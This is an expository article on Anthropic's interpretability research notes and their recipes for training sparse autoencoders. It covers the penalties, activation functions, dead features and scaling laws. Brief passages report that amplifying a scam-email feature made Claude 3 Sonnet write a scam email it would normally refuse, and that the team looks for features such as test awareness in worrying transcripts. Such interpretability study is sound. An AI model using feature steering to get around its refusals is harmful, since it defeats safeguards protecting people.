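# Anthropic's Circuits Updates and their recipes for training sparse autoencoders

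## What are the Circuits Updates, and what problem do their training recipes address?

Circuits Updates are informal collections of short research notes by the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. The team studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. It posts the notes on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, alongside its full-length papers. Several notes explain how the team trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a language model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to understand. The best known of these, "Update on how we train SAEs", came out in April 2024.

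The disclaimer at the top of the issues has barely changed since the first, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). There, the team described the contents as developing ideas. It expected to publish more on some of them within months and thought others too minor ever to become papers. It asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting rather than "a mature paper". More than three years later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published a note in *Circuits Updates* under the same wording.

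The long papers on the site are more detailed than the updates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) has 24 authors and describes one project. It includes a statement of the problem, detailed studies of single features, appendices on training, and an interactive browser for the features of 90 dictionaries. The team has also published comments on its papers, including some from reviewers of early drafts. The April 2024 training note, by contrast, has five authors and is a page or two long. Its issue contains eight other items, including a list of job openings and a short essay on a discarded theory of heat.

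The first two issues appeared on 24 May and 18 July 2023. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated listing of the site's posts, eight followed in 2024 and seven in 2025. The pace was uneven. The team skipped May 2024, when it released a major paper, and published every month from July to November 2025. In the September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team called them "monthly updates". The first issue of 2026, dated May, did not appear until 1 June, and others followed at the end of June and in October. The 2026 issues are also much thinner, with one note each.

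The October 2026 note concerns a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. This fits a wider change in the team's priorities. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing whole models into components and toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The team still uses SAEs, however. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* how it takes transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and looks for active SAE features, such as those for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being tested.

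### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation for each token. In MLP layers, each number in the activation is the output of one neuron. In the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the individual numbers don't correspond to any obvious unit of the network.

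Many neurons in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of input, which makes the network harder to understand. Bricken and colleagues describe one such neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Superposition is the explanation that led to SAEs. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, or its own combination of neurons. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. The features then overlap a little, and each neuron helps represent several of them. This overlap does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once.

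Superposition was always a conjecture. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which developed SAEs independently of Anthropic, called it one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire now challenges it directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in Inception v1, an image model that supplied some of the classic examples. He blames flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. With later architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that MLP neurons in language models are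 sparse and that short descriptions fit them. If these results hold up broadly, there is less reason to train an SAE. Anthropic's team has not dropped the older view, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from superposition and polysemantic neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE holds a dictionary of features, usually many more than there are numbers in the activation. Each feature has a direction, and on each input it has a strength, which is zero most of the time. The encoder works out the strengths from the activation. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to those strengths. In the notation of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for an activation x:

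Encoder: f_i(x) = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )_i

Decoder: x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The encoder first subtracts a fixed vector, b_d, from the activation. It multiplies the result by the matrix W_e, which has one row per feature, so each feature gets a score for how well the activation matches its row. It adds a bias from b_e to each score. ReLU then turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The decoder multiplies each direction d_i, which is a column of the decoder matrix W_d, by its strength f_i, sums the results and adds b_d back.

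In a small example, an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All biases are zero, and each encoder row equals the matching direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes scores of 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns exactly (2, 0), even though the dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers.

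Now suppose the first and second features are both present with strength 2. The activation is their sum, about (1, 1.74). The scores are about 1, 1 and −2, so the SAE finds the right two features at half their true strength and returns (0.5, 0.87). The method depends on sparsity because the two directions point partly against each other, and this encoder cannot undo the interference.

Nobody knows a real model's directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

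Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of all features and so pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the trade-off between the two terms, and a higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

Finding sparse combinations of directions is an old problem called dictionary learning, and stronger algorithms than the SAE exist for it. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE because it can handle very large datasets and because it resembles a model's own MLP layers, which makes it less likely to find structure that the model could never use. But Anthropic had already noted in May 2023 that SAEs were more fragile than the classical methods and more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks before training.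 Much of the interest in training recipes comes from that fragility.

### What researchers measure

The notes repeatedly use MSE, L0 and L1. MSE, or reconstruction error, is the first term of the loss, averaged over many inputs. L0 is the average number of active features per input, and L1 is the average sum of their strengths. In the toy example, the first input has an error of 0, one active feature and a total strength of 2. The second has an error of about 1, two active features and a total strength of 2. Averaged over the two inputs, MSE is about 0.5, L0 is 1.5 and L1 is 2.

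The fourth measure is the fraction of cross-entropy loss recovered. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the language model predicts the next token. Researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and see how much the loss rises. They usually compare this with the rise from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with zeros and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 1.8 of the 2.0 increase, or 90%. This measure can reveal problems that MSE misses, because a small reconstruction error can greatly worsen the model's predictions if it falls in an important direction.

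None of the four shows whether a person can understand the features. A dictionary with one entry for every activation in the training data could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, without explaining anything. Anthropic's team had a similar problem with small networks that classify handwritten digits. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), it reported that a low error required either about as many features as there were examples in the dataset, or many active features on each example. The team had hoped for an "elbow" in the error that would mark the right number of features, but found none.

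In its May 2023 issue, the team proposed measuring the total information needed to write down both the dictionary and the feature strengths. A bigger dictionary takes more information, while sparser strengths take less, so the total might indicate the right dictionary size. This worked on synthetic data, where the curve of error against total information visibly bounced when the dictionary had the true number of features. Real models were harder, and by October Bricken and colleagues had spent "quite some time" looking for a metric without finding a satisfactory one. They wanted a person to be able to say when each feature activates and how it then affects the model's output, and both require judgement.

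The team fell back on the training loss. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, it called the loss a useful proxy but warned that its link to the usefulness of the features is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale. Losses at different values of λ aren't comparable, so the team picks λ by looking at which features help most in later analysis. L0 is also an imperfect measure. In some cases, when the team trained an SAE with half as many features for twice as long, L0 fell by 30% while MSE and L1 changed by less than 1%.

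Inspecting features by hand is also an imperfect check. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied two features from a related kind of dictionary. Both activated on the word "green", and the examples that activated them most strongly looked alike. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

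### The October 2023 recipe and its troubles

*Towards Monosemanticity* was the starting point for the later recipes. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. More training data made the features subjectively "sharper".

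They used the plain L1 penalty from the formula above and held every decoder column at length one. Without such a constraint, training could make a column a hundred times longer and the matching strength a hundred times smaller. This would cut the penalty on that feature by 99% without changing the reconstruction or making the SAE any sparser. The recipe also included the pre-encoder bias, the vector b_d that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The team had found the bias terms quite important to performance in toy models.

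The last part of the recipe was resampling, a remedy for dead features, which stop activating on any input. ReLU makes these features hard to revive because a feature whose score is negative on every input always has a strength of zero, so training provides no signal for improving it. At intervals, the team checked for features that had not activated for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

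Resampling worked well enough for a one-layer model, but by January 2024 the team was applying SAEs to models with billions of parameters, where resampling was no longer sufficient. Anthropic reported that the share of dead features grew with SAE size and could easily exceed 50% in very large SAEs, even with resampling. Dead features take up computing time and contribute nothing. In the same issue, the team proposed replacing resampling with ghost grads, an extra loss term that sends a training signal to dead features.

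Anthropic reported in its April note that, with large dictionaries, the 2023 recipe frequently gave a higher loss, many dead features, or many nearly identical ones. Anthropic gave no figures for these problems, so the January estimate is the better guide to how severe the waste could be. A large dictionary can match a small one by leaving its extra features unused, so if the loss doesn't fall as the dictionary grows, the training is at fault. Near-duplicates waste capacity much as dead features do, and resampling doesn't remove them because they still activate.

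## How does the April 2024 recipe work, and how well did it do?

The April 2024 recipe keeps the basic design of the 2023 SAE but changes the penalty, the scaling of the data and most of the training settings. Anthropic made these changes to lower the training loss, and judged them by that measure. The decoder works as before. For an activation x of n numbers, the encoder and the loss are:

Encoder: f_i(x) = ReLU( W_e x + b_e )_i

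Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The encoder no longer subtracts b_d from the activation. This doesn't limit what the SAE can learn, because subtracting b_d only shifts each feature's score by a constant, and b_e can supply the same shift. The more important difference is the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the feature's decoder column (called its decoder norm).

### The decoder-norm-weighted penalty

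Bricken and colleagues had fixed the norm of every decoder column at one, so that training couldn't lower the L1 penalty by shrinking the features' strengths and lengthening their columns to compensate. The April recipe lets the norms vary and prevents this by multiplying each feature's strength by its column's norm in the penalty.

Suppose training turns a feature with strength 2 and norm 1 into one with strength 0.02 and norm 100. A plain L1 penalty would drop from 2 to 0.02, but the weighted penalty would stay at 2 (0.02 × 100).

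Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that an SAE with an L1 penalty needs either the length-one constraint or the weighted penalty.

Anthropic's team believed that the new penalty was their most important change, but they didn't explain why it helped or publish a test of it alone. An SAE with free norms can be converted into one with norms of one at the same loss, so the lowest possible loss is the same under both rules, and any gain must come from how training proceeds. Free norms avoid two operations that fixed norms require at every step. Gao and colleagues, following the 2023 method, reset the column norms to one after each update and removed the part of the gradient that pointed along each column, to account for how the resets interact with the optimiser.

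Anthropic does this conversion after training to simplify its analysis code. It multiplies each feature's encoder row and bias by the feature's decoder norm, then divides the decoder column by that norm. A feature with strength 0.5 and norm 4 becomes a feature with strength 2 and norm 1. The output stays the same because multiplying a score by 4 before the ReLU also multiplies the result by 4. A feature's strength then equals the length of the vector it adds, so strengths are comparable across features.

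### Shrinkage

The weighted penalty still makes active features too weak. If a single feature should contribute a vector of length 2 but actually contributes length g, then with λ = 1, training minimises (2 − g)² + g. The minimum is at g = 1.5, where the loss is 1.75, compared with 2 for perfect reconstruction at g = 2. Splitting g differently between strength and norm makes no difference, since only their product appears in the loss.

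For a lone feature with target t, the best contribution is t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. At the recipe's default of λ = 5, the feature contributes 2.5 less than its target, or nothing if the target is below 2.5. The penalty is meant to remove weak features, but it also shrinks strong ones by the same amount.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this effect in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), published in the same month as Anthropic's note. They calculated how much larger an SAE's reconstructions would have to be to minimise the error. Reconstructions from ordinary L1-trained SAEs were consistently too small, and increasingly so as λ rose. Their SAEs held decoder norms at one, but the result should carry over to the April recipe, because folding turns one kind of SAE into the other. Gao and colleagues found the same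 bias by fixing the decoder and the set of active features, then searching for the feature strengths that gave the lowest error. For L1-trained SAEs, these strengths were higher on average than the original ones.

Anthropic listed shrinkage as an area for improvement and thought an adjustment after training might help. The DeepMind results suggest that this would recover only part of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues built a "gated" SAE, which determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first of these. When they froze an ordinary SAE's directions and corrected its strengths, they got only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement. The L1 penalty had apparently also made the learned directions worse, which correcting the strengths cannot fix.

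### Scaling the data

Before training, the team multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length of an activation vector is √n, where n is the vector's dimension. For n = 512, that is about 22.6.

Scale matters because it affects the two terms of the loss differently. Multiplying every activation by s multiplies the squared error by s² but the penalty only by s, since the features must become s times stronger to match. Doubling the activations therefore halves the effect of λ, so a value of λ means little unless the scaling is also given. Gao and colleagues, who scaled each activation to length one, tried values between 0.0017 and 0.017 for their L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, far below Anthropic's 5.

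Anthropic wanted the same λ to have the same effect in transformers of different sizes. The note doesn't demonstrate that it does, and the one-feature example gives some reason for doubt. At λ = 5, the feature loses 2.5 whatever the model's size. That is 11% of the average activation length when n is 512, but less than 3% when n is 8,192. The effect would be the same in both models only if individual features stayed about the same size while whole activations grew, for example because larger models had more features active at once.

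Using a single constant also preserves the differences in length between activations, so longer activations count for more in the loss. Gao and colleagues scaled each activation separately, which gives all activations equal weight. They thought one of the main effects of this was to reduce the influence of the first tokens in a text.

### The other settings

Both biases start at zero. The decoder columns start in random directions with a common norm between 0.05 and 1. The team said it chose this norm in an unprincipled way and suggested 0.1 for most cases. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic gave no reason for this choice, but Gao and colleagues independently adopted the same idea, and in their tests it substantially lowered the reconstruction error and helped prevent dead features.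 Their tests used TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, so the benefit for an L1-trained SAE may differ.

The team thought the initialisation still needed improvement, because the starting error rises with the number of features. At the start of training, about half of all features are active on any input, and each adds a little to the reconstruction. For activations of 512 numbers and decoder norms of 0.1, the first reconstruction averages about 1.3 times the size of the activation with 131,072 features, and about 10 times its size with a million.

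The team shuffles the activations and trains with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. They set the parameters that control those averages to the usual defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, and use no weight decay, which would pull all weights toward zero. They suggest a default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 200,000 training steps, but vary both with the amount of compute. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. Gao and colleagues tried several such schedules and found no consistent reduction in the data they needed, but noticed that lower learning rates tended to leave fewer dead features.

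Each step uses a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 activations. The team believed this was below the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches bring little further speed-up per step. At 4,096, the default run covers about 820 million activations, roughly a tenth of the 8 billion used in 2023. The team also clips the gradient, scaling it down to an overall length of 1 whenever it is longer. They thought a better initialisation might make clipping unnecessary. Gao and colleagues needed clipping to keep training stable on GPT-4, but not on the much smaller GPT-2.

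λ starts at zero and rises in a straight line to its final value over the first 5% of steps, or 10,000 steps in a default run. This gives features time to find useful directions before the penalty starts to push them to zero. Anthropic didn't test the warm-up separately. Gao and colleagues used it in place of resampling, together with the weighted penalty, when they trained L1 SAEs on GPT-4 for comparison with their own method, and they reported few dead features in their comparison SAEs generally.

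The recipe drops resampling and ghost grads. Fewer than 1% of features were dead (inactive over 10 million samples) at the end of training, and neither method lowered the loss further. The team left open the possibility of resampling features that are active but of little value.

### Results on small models

Anthropic published results for SAEs with 131,072 features at three places in two small transformers. Each cell in the table below lists L0, then the share of cross-entropy loss recovered.

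| λ | One-layer model, MLP | Four-layer model, MLP | Four-layer model, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6; 98.3% | 264.0; 96.8% | 81.6; 95.7% |
| 5 | 38.7; 96.4% | 69.9; 92.9% | 33.2; 90.4% |
| 10 | 20.1; 91.4% | 26.5; 88.4% | 8.7; 83.9% |

At λ = 5, the SAE for the one-layer model recovered 96.4% of the loss with about 39 of its 131,072 features active. In the residual stream, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active features by almost 90% and lowered the share of loss recovered by about 12 percentage points. The same λ gave quite different sparsity in the three places, even after the scaling step.

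The table has no results from the 2023 recipe, so it doesn't show how much the new recipe improved on the old one. The claim of improvement rests on the team's reports that its old setup had trouble with large dictionaries and that, with the new one, the loss fell consistently as the dictionary grew.

The recovery figures can also make an SAE look better than it is, especially in the residual stream. The usual baseline there replaces the activations with zeros, which erases everything the earlier layers have computed. The language model then predicts text so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet with the SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

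The team decided whether to adopt a change by comparing losses across several values of λ, dictionary sizes, model sizes and places in the model. It looked for a consistent drop of at least 1%, or a simpler method with about the same loss. It was more wary of L0, which it had seen drop by 30%. One likely cause of such swings is that L0 counts a barely active feature the same as a strong one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that ordinary SAEs tend to have many weakly active features, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction.

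### Choosing the dictionary size and training time

A companion note in the same April issue, "Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning", covers how to divide a fixed amount of compute between more features and more training steps. If the activation size and batch size stay the same, the compute needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of steps, so a researcher can train twice as many features for half as many steps with the same compute. To find the best split, the team trained SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer with many combinations of features and steps, then looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute, using λ = 5.

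A month later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the recipe and the scaling method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. With the best split of compute between features and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. Since compute is proportional to their product, a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward slightly more than ten times as many features and slightly less than ten times as many steps. The best learning rate fell as compute rose.

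Templeton and colleagues used these trends to choose learning rates for their larger runs and the number of steps for their largest SAE, which had about 34 million features. They also trained SAEs with about 1 million and 4 million features. All three averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

However, dead features came back in the larger SAEs. By much the same definition as in April, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with only about 12 million working features. In April the team had reported scaling to "single digit millions" of features without issues, across a variety of transformers. On Sonnet, about a third of the features were already dead at 4 million. The April figure of less than 1% evidently did not hold for larger dictionaries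 on a production model.

Gao and colleagues followed the companion note's approach on GPT-4 and also found a power law, but they called the method "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Seeking the lowest loss for a given amount of compute makes sense for language models, because people train them for their predictions. But people train SAEs for the features, and a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily whether or not its features are better. This objection also applies to Anthropic's loss, because the L1 penalty depends on the strength of active features and not on the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs until they stopped improving. The data this required grew more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6 or 0.65. They recommended an amount of training somewhere between those of the two approaches.

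Anthropic warned that the details of its trends would probably depend on the model and the layer, and suggested that other groups run their own sweeps. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scaling law came from a single layer, and examines how the law changes across layers. It also separates the error that a larger dictionary can remove from the error that no dictionary can remove at a given L0. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models dictionary size and activation diversity jointly. Templeton and colleagues could treat training steps and data as the same thing because they used each activation only once. When data is limited, extra steps repeat activations and bring diminishing returns.

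### What the authors left open

The April 2024 Circuits Update doesn't ablate every decision in its recipe, that is, remove each change in turn to see what difference it made. It says that some parts could probably be simplified. This makes it hard for someone copying the recipe to tell which settings are needed to lower the loss.

They also said that they had focused on lowering the loss and hadn't addressed the fact that it isn't the final goal. Templeton and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence by studying the features themselves. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When they raised another, associated with scam emails, to ten times its maximum strength, Sonnet wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. The recipe can therefore produce features that are meaningful and affect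 the model's behaviour. But Templeton and colleagues didn't compare these features with ones from the 2023 recipe on the same model, so their results don't show that the lower loss made the features better. The team had already found that a tanh-based penalty improved its proxy metrics but made the features harder to interpret.

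## How did later notes change the recipe?

In January 2025, Anthropic's team published a second full recipe, with a new activation function, a new penalty and mostly new settings. The penalty used tanh, a function that rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. The team had tried and rejected this kind of penalty eleven months earlier.

### Why the team first rejected tanh

The first attempt was meant to cure shrinkage, which the team partly blamed for its SAEs recovering less of the MLP loss than it had hoped. In February 2024, Anthropic described replacing the L1 penalty on a feature of strength x with

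(A/B) tanh(Bx)

A sets how hard the penalty pushes down on a barely active feature, and B sets how quickly that push fades as the activation grows. With B = 4, the push falls to 86% of its full value at an activation of 0.1, to 7% at 0.5, and to about 0.1% at 1. An L1 penalty pushes equally hard at every activation. The tanh penalty still removes marginal features but barely shrinks strong ones.

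SAEs trained this way had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to features that activate very often. These SAEs had many more of them than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and the most frequent ones fired on over 10% of inputs.

The team varied A and B widely and tried small changes to the SAE's design, but couldn't get rid of the frequent features. One theory was that L1 works partly because it also penalises strong activations. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty would eliminate the frequent features, but increasing the penalty did not. The team set tanh aside, writing that it "no longer seems promising".

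### Testing features as well as losses

Other groups were meanwhile proposing fixes for shrinkage. In the June 2024 issue, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic's team compared ordinary SAEs with two of these, TopK and gated SAEs. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), Google DeepMind's paper on JumpReLU, reports that they found TopK and gated SAEs about equally interpretable overall. However, TopK SAEs tended to have more high-frequency features than gated ones, and these tended to be less interpretable when L0 was high.

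The new designs usually had a lower reconstruction error at a given L0. Anthropic's team worried that this might only be because the designs optimised L0 more directly than an L1 penalty does. The August 2024 issue therefore introduced two tests of the features themselves, both measuring how well Claude can predict when a feature activates.

For the contrastive test, Claude writes pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. If a feature activates on only one sentence of a pair, Claude sees other texts that activate the feature and guesses which sentence activated it. This catches, for example, a supposed "flower" feature that responds to one kind of flower but not another. For the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples for two features and guesses which feature another text would activate.

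The team tested six SAE variants on a medium-sized model and used Claude 3 Haiku to make the guesses. The standard SAE had about 260,000 features and trained on 400 million tokens. The newer designs all beat standard SAEs, but the tests were too coarse to rank them against each other. The team had added the main change from each outside paper to its own settings rather than reproducing each method exactly.

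These results are weaker evidence about whether a lower loss means better features. The team had developed many possible metrics and kept three that improved as the loss fell on ordinary SAEs, citing a "strong prior" that a lower loss goes with better features. Because the team chose metrics that agreed with the loss, that agreement can't confirm the prior.

The first tanh experiment had already shown that better proxy metrics can come with worse features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show one way this can happen. They built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on an average input, and trained an SAE that could use only five. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same limit. The trained SAE did better because each of its features blended true features that tend to occur together. When the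 SAE could use 11 features, it learned the true ones exactly.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the L0 at which the decoder columns overlap least. On Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, this matched the L0 at which the features were most useful for detecting known concepts. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. When L0 is too low, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error can have the wrong features.

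### How tanh came back

The August 2024 issue also reported that the problem with tanh had gone away. SAEs trained with tanh now had about as many high-frequency features as the other variants, and these features were roughly as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the April 2024 changes had fixed the problem, but the team had not run ablations to find out which change was responsible.

The newer designs in general still had high-frequency features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, but these were fewer than 80 of the dictionary's 131,072 features (under 0.06%). A few such features were a minor drawback, and tanh no longer looked worse than the alternatives.

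### The January 2025 recipe

The recipe in Anthropic's January 2025 issue keeps the decoder from April 2024. For an ordinary SAE, the encoder and the loss are:

Encoder: f_i(x) = JumpReLU( (W_e x + b_e)_i , θ_i )

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i tanh( 4 f_i(x) ‖d_i‖ ) + pre-act loss

JumpReLU outputs zero if a feature's score is at or below its threshold θ_i, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. Suppose a feature often scores up to 1 on inputs where it isn't present, and 3, its true strength, where it is. An SAE with ReLU can remove the false positives by lowering the feature's bias by 1, but this also lowers the output from 3 to 2 where the feature is present. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 removes the false positives and keeps the output at 3.

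Each feature learns its own threshold, which is difficult because of the jump. A tiny change in the threshold usually has no effect on a given input, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, because raising the threshold silences the feature on a few more of them. The recipe handles this with a straight-through estimator, a substitute gradient at the jump. If a score lies within a window of width ε around the threshold θ, training treats a small rise in the threshold as lowering the feature's strength by θ/ε times that rise.

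The technique comes from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al., July 2024), which showed that averaging the substitute gradient over a batch estimates how the expected loss changes with the threshold. The paper's penalty adds λ to the loss for each active feature, so a threshold settles where keeping its feature active on a borderline input reduces the squared error by λ on average.

Anthropic's version applies the substitute gradient to all of the SAE's parameters, whereas DeepMind applied it only to the thresholds. In DeepMind's version, training adjusted the encoder and decoder weights only to reconstruct the activations, and the thresholds controlled sparsity. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of the two choices.

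The tanh penalty is close to a smooth version of DeepMind's count. When a feature's strength times its decoder norm is 1, the tanh term is tanh(4), or about 0.999, so each clearly active feature adds about λ to the loss however strong it is. In the earlier example of a lone feature that should contribute a vector of length 10, the April recipe with λ = 5 gives a length of 7.5, while the January recipe with λ = 20 gives almost exactly 10. But the January recipe removes more weak features. Keeping one adds about 20 to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if the target vector is longer than √20, or about 4.5, compared with 2.5 in April.

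Two other changes deal with dead features. The first is the pre-act loss, a small penalty on silent features that increases with how far their scores fall below the threshold. It gives these features a training signal on every input, which ReLU and JumpReLU alone do not. Its coefficient is small, 3 × 10⁻⁶, because almost all features are silent on any one input. If a million silent features with decoder norms of 1 each score 1 below their thresholds, together they add 3 to the loss. The team called the penalty extremely helpful against dead features but gave no figures.

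The second change is to the initial encoder biases. The team uses a sample of the data to set each bias so that its feature activates on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of features. About 10,000 features therefore activate on each input at the start of training, whatever the size of the dictionary. In the April recipe, about half of the features activated on each input at the start.

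| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU with learned thresholds |
| Penalty on each feature | λ × strength × decoder norm | λ × tanh(4 × strength × decoder norm) |
| Default learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| λ warm-up | First 5% of training | All of training |
| Unchanged | Data scaling, Adam settings, learning-rate decay over the last 20%, gradient clipping at 1 | Same |

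Because λ now rises throughout training, the SAE starts with many active features and keeps getting sparser until the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide some support for starting with too many active features rather than too few. On their artificial data, SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to the correct 11 still learned the true features, while SAEs that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. However, their SAEs then trained at the final L0 for another 5,000 steps, while Anthropic's reach the final λ only on the last step.

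As in April, the team hadn't tested every choice separately. It also published no results with the January recipe, not even a table like April's, so the only evidence for it is the August tests and the team's own experience.

### What someone implementing it has to work out

Several details of the January note are inconsistent or incomplete, though some of these problems are harmless. For example, the team lists the decoder matrix as n × o, where n and o are the sizes of the SAE's input and output, but a matrix of that shape can't multiply a list of m feature strengths. It has to be o × m, which for an ordinary SAE is n × m.

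The value of λ matters more. The team first mentions values "around 10" and later calls 20 a reasonable default. For a lone feature, this increase raises the minimum length of a target worth representing from about 3.2 to 4.5. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the open-source library SAELens, uses a coefficient of 5 in its example of Anthropic's setup. Its examples for L1 and gated SAEs use the same number, so it is probably a placeholder rather than a tuned value.

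The published formula for the pre-act loss also appears to contain a mistake. It measures how far a feature's strength after JumpReLU falls below the threshold. For a silent feature that strength is always zero, so the formula gives the encoder no signal to raise the feature's score. The loss can still lower the threshold, but the threshold always stays above zero, so a feature whose scores are all negative would remain dead. The name "pre-act" and the team's description suggest that the formula should use the score before JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who trained their SAEs with SAELens, write it that way.

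The starting threshold is easy to misread too. The team stores the logarithm of each threshold as t and starts t at 0.1. Read literally, this means the threshold itself starts at e^0.1, or about 1.1. The SAELens example sets the initial threshold to 0.1, about one eleventh of that. With Anthropic's window width of 2, the window runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 under the literal reading and from −0.9 to 1.1 with the SAELens value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that a window reaching below zero lets negative scores bias the gradient, and they apply a ReLU to the scores first to prevent this.

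It is also unclear how the substitute gradient reaches the encoder. The team says it does, but the derivative it gives for the encoder's scores is the usual one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The bias rule works only for large dictionaries, because 10,000/m is the fraction of inputs on which each feature should activate and can't exceed 1. With 4,096 features, it is 2.4.

SAELens closely follows the note's other main settings, including the tanh scale of 4, the pre-act coefficient and the warm-up over all of training. Decode Research also supports DeepMind's original penalty, but finds Anthropic's a bit easier to train and advises using at least 2 billion tokens with DeepMind's.

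### Crosscoders

The January recipe also covers crosscoders, which the team had introduced in October 2024. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers of a model at once. Each feature has one strength per input but a separate decoder column for each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the April penalty by multiplying each feature's strength by the sum of its decoder norms across layers:

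λ Σ_i f_i(x) ( ‖d_i¹‖ + ‖d_i²‖ + … )

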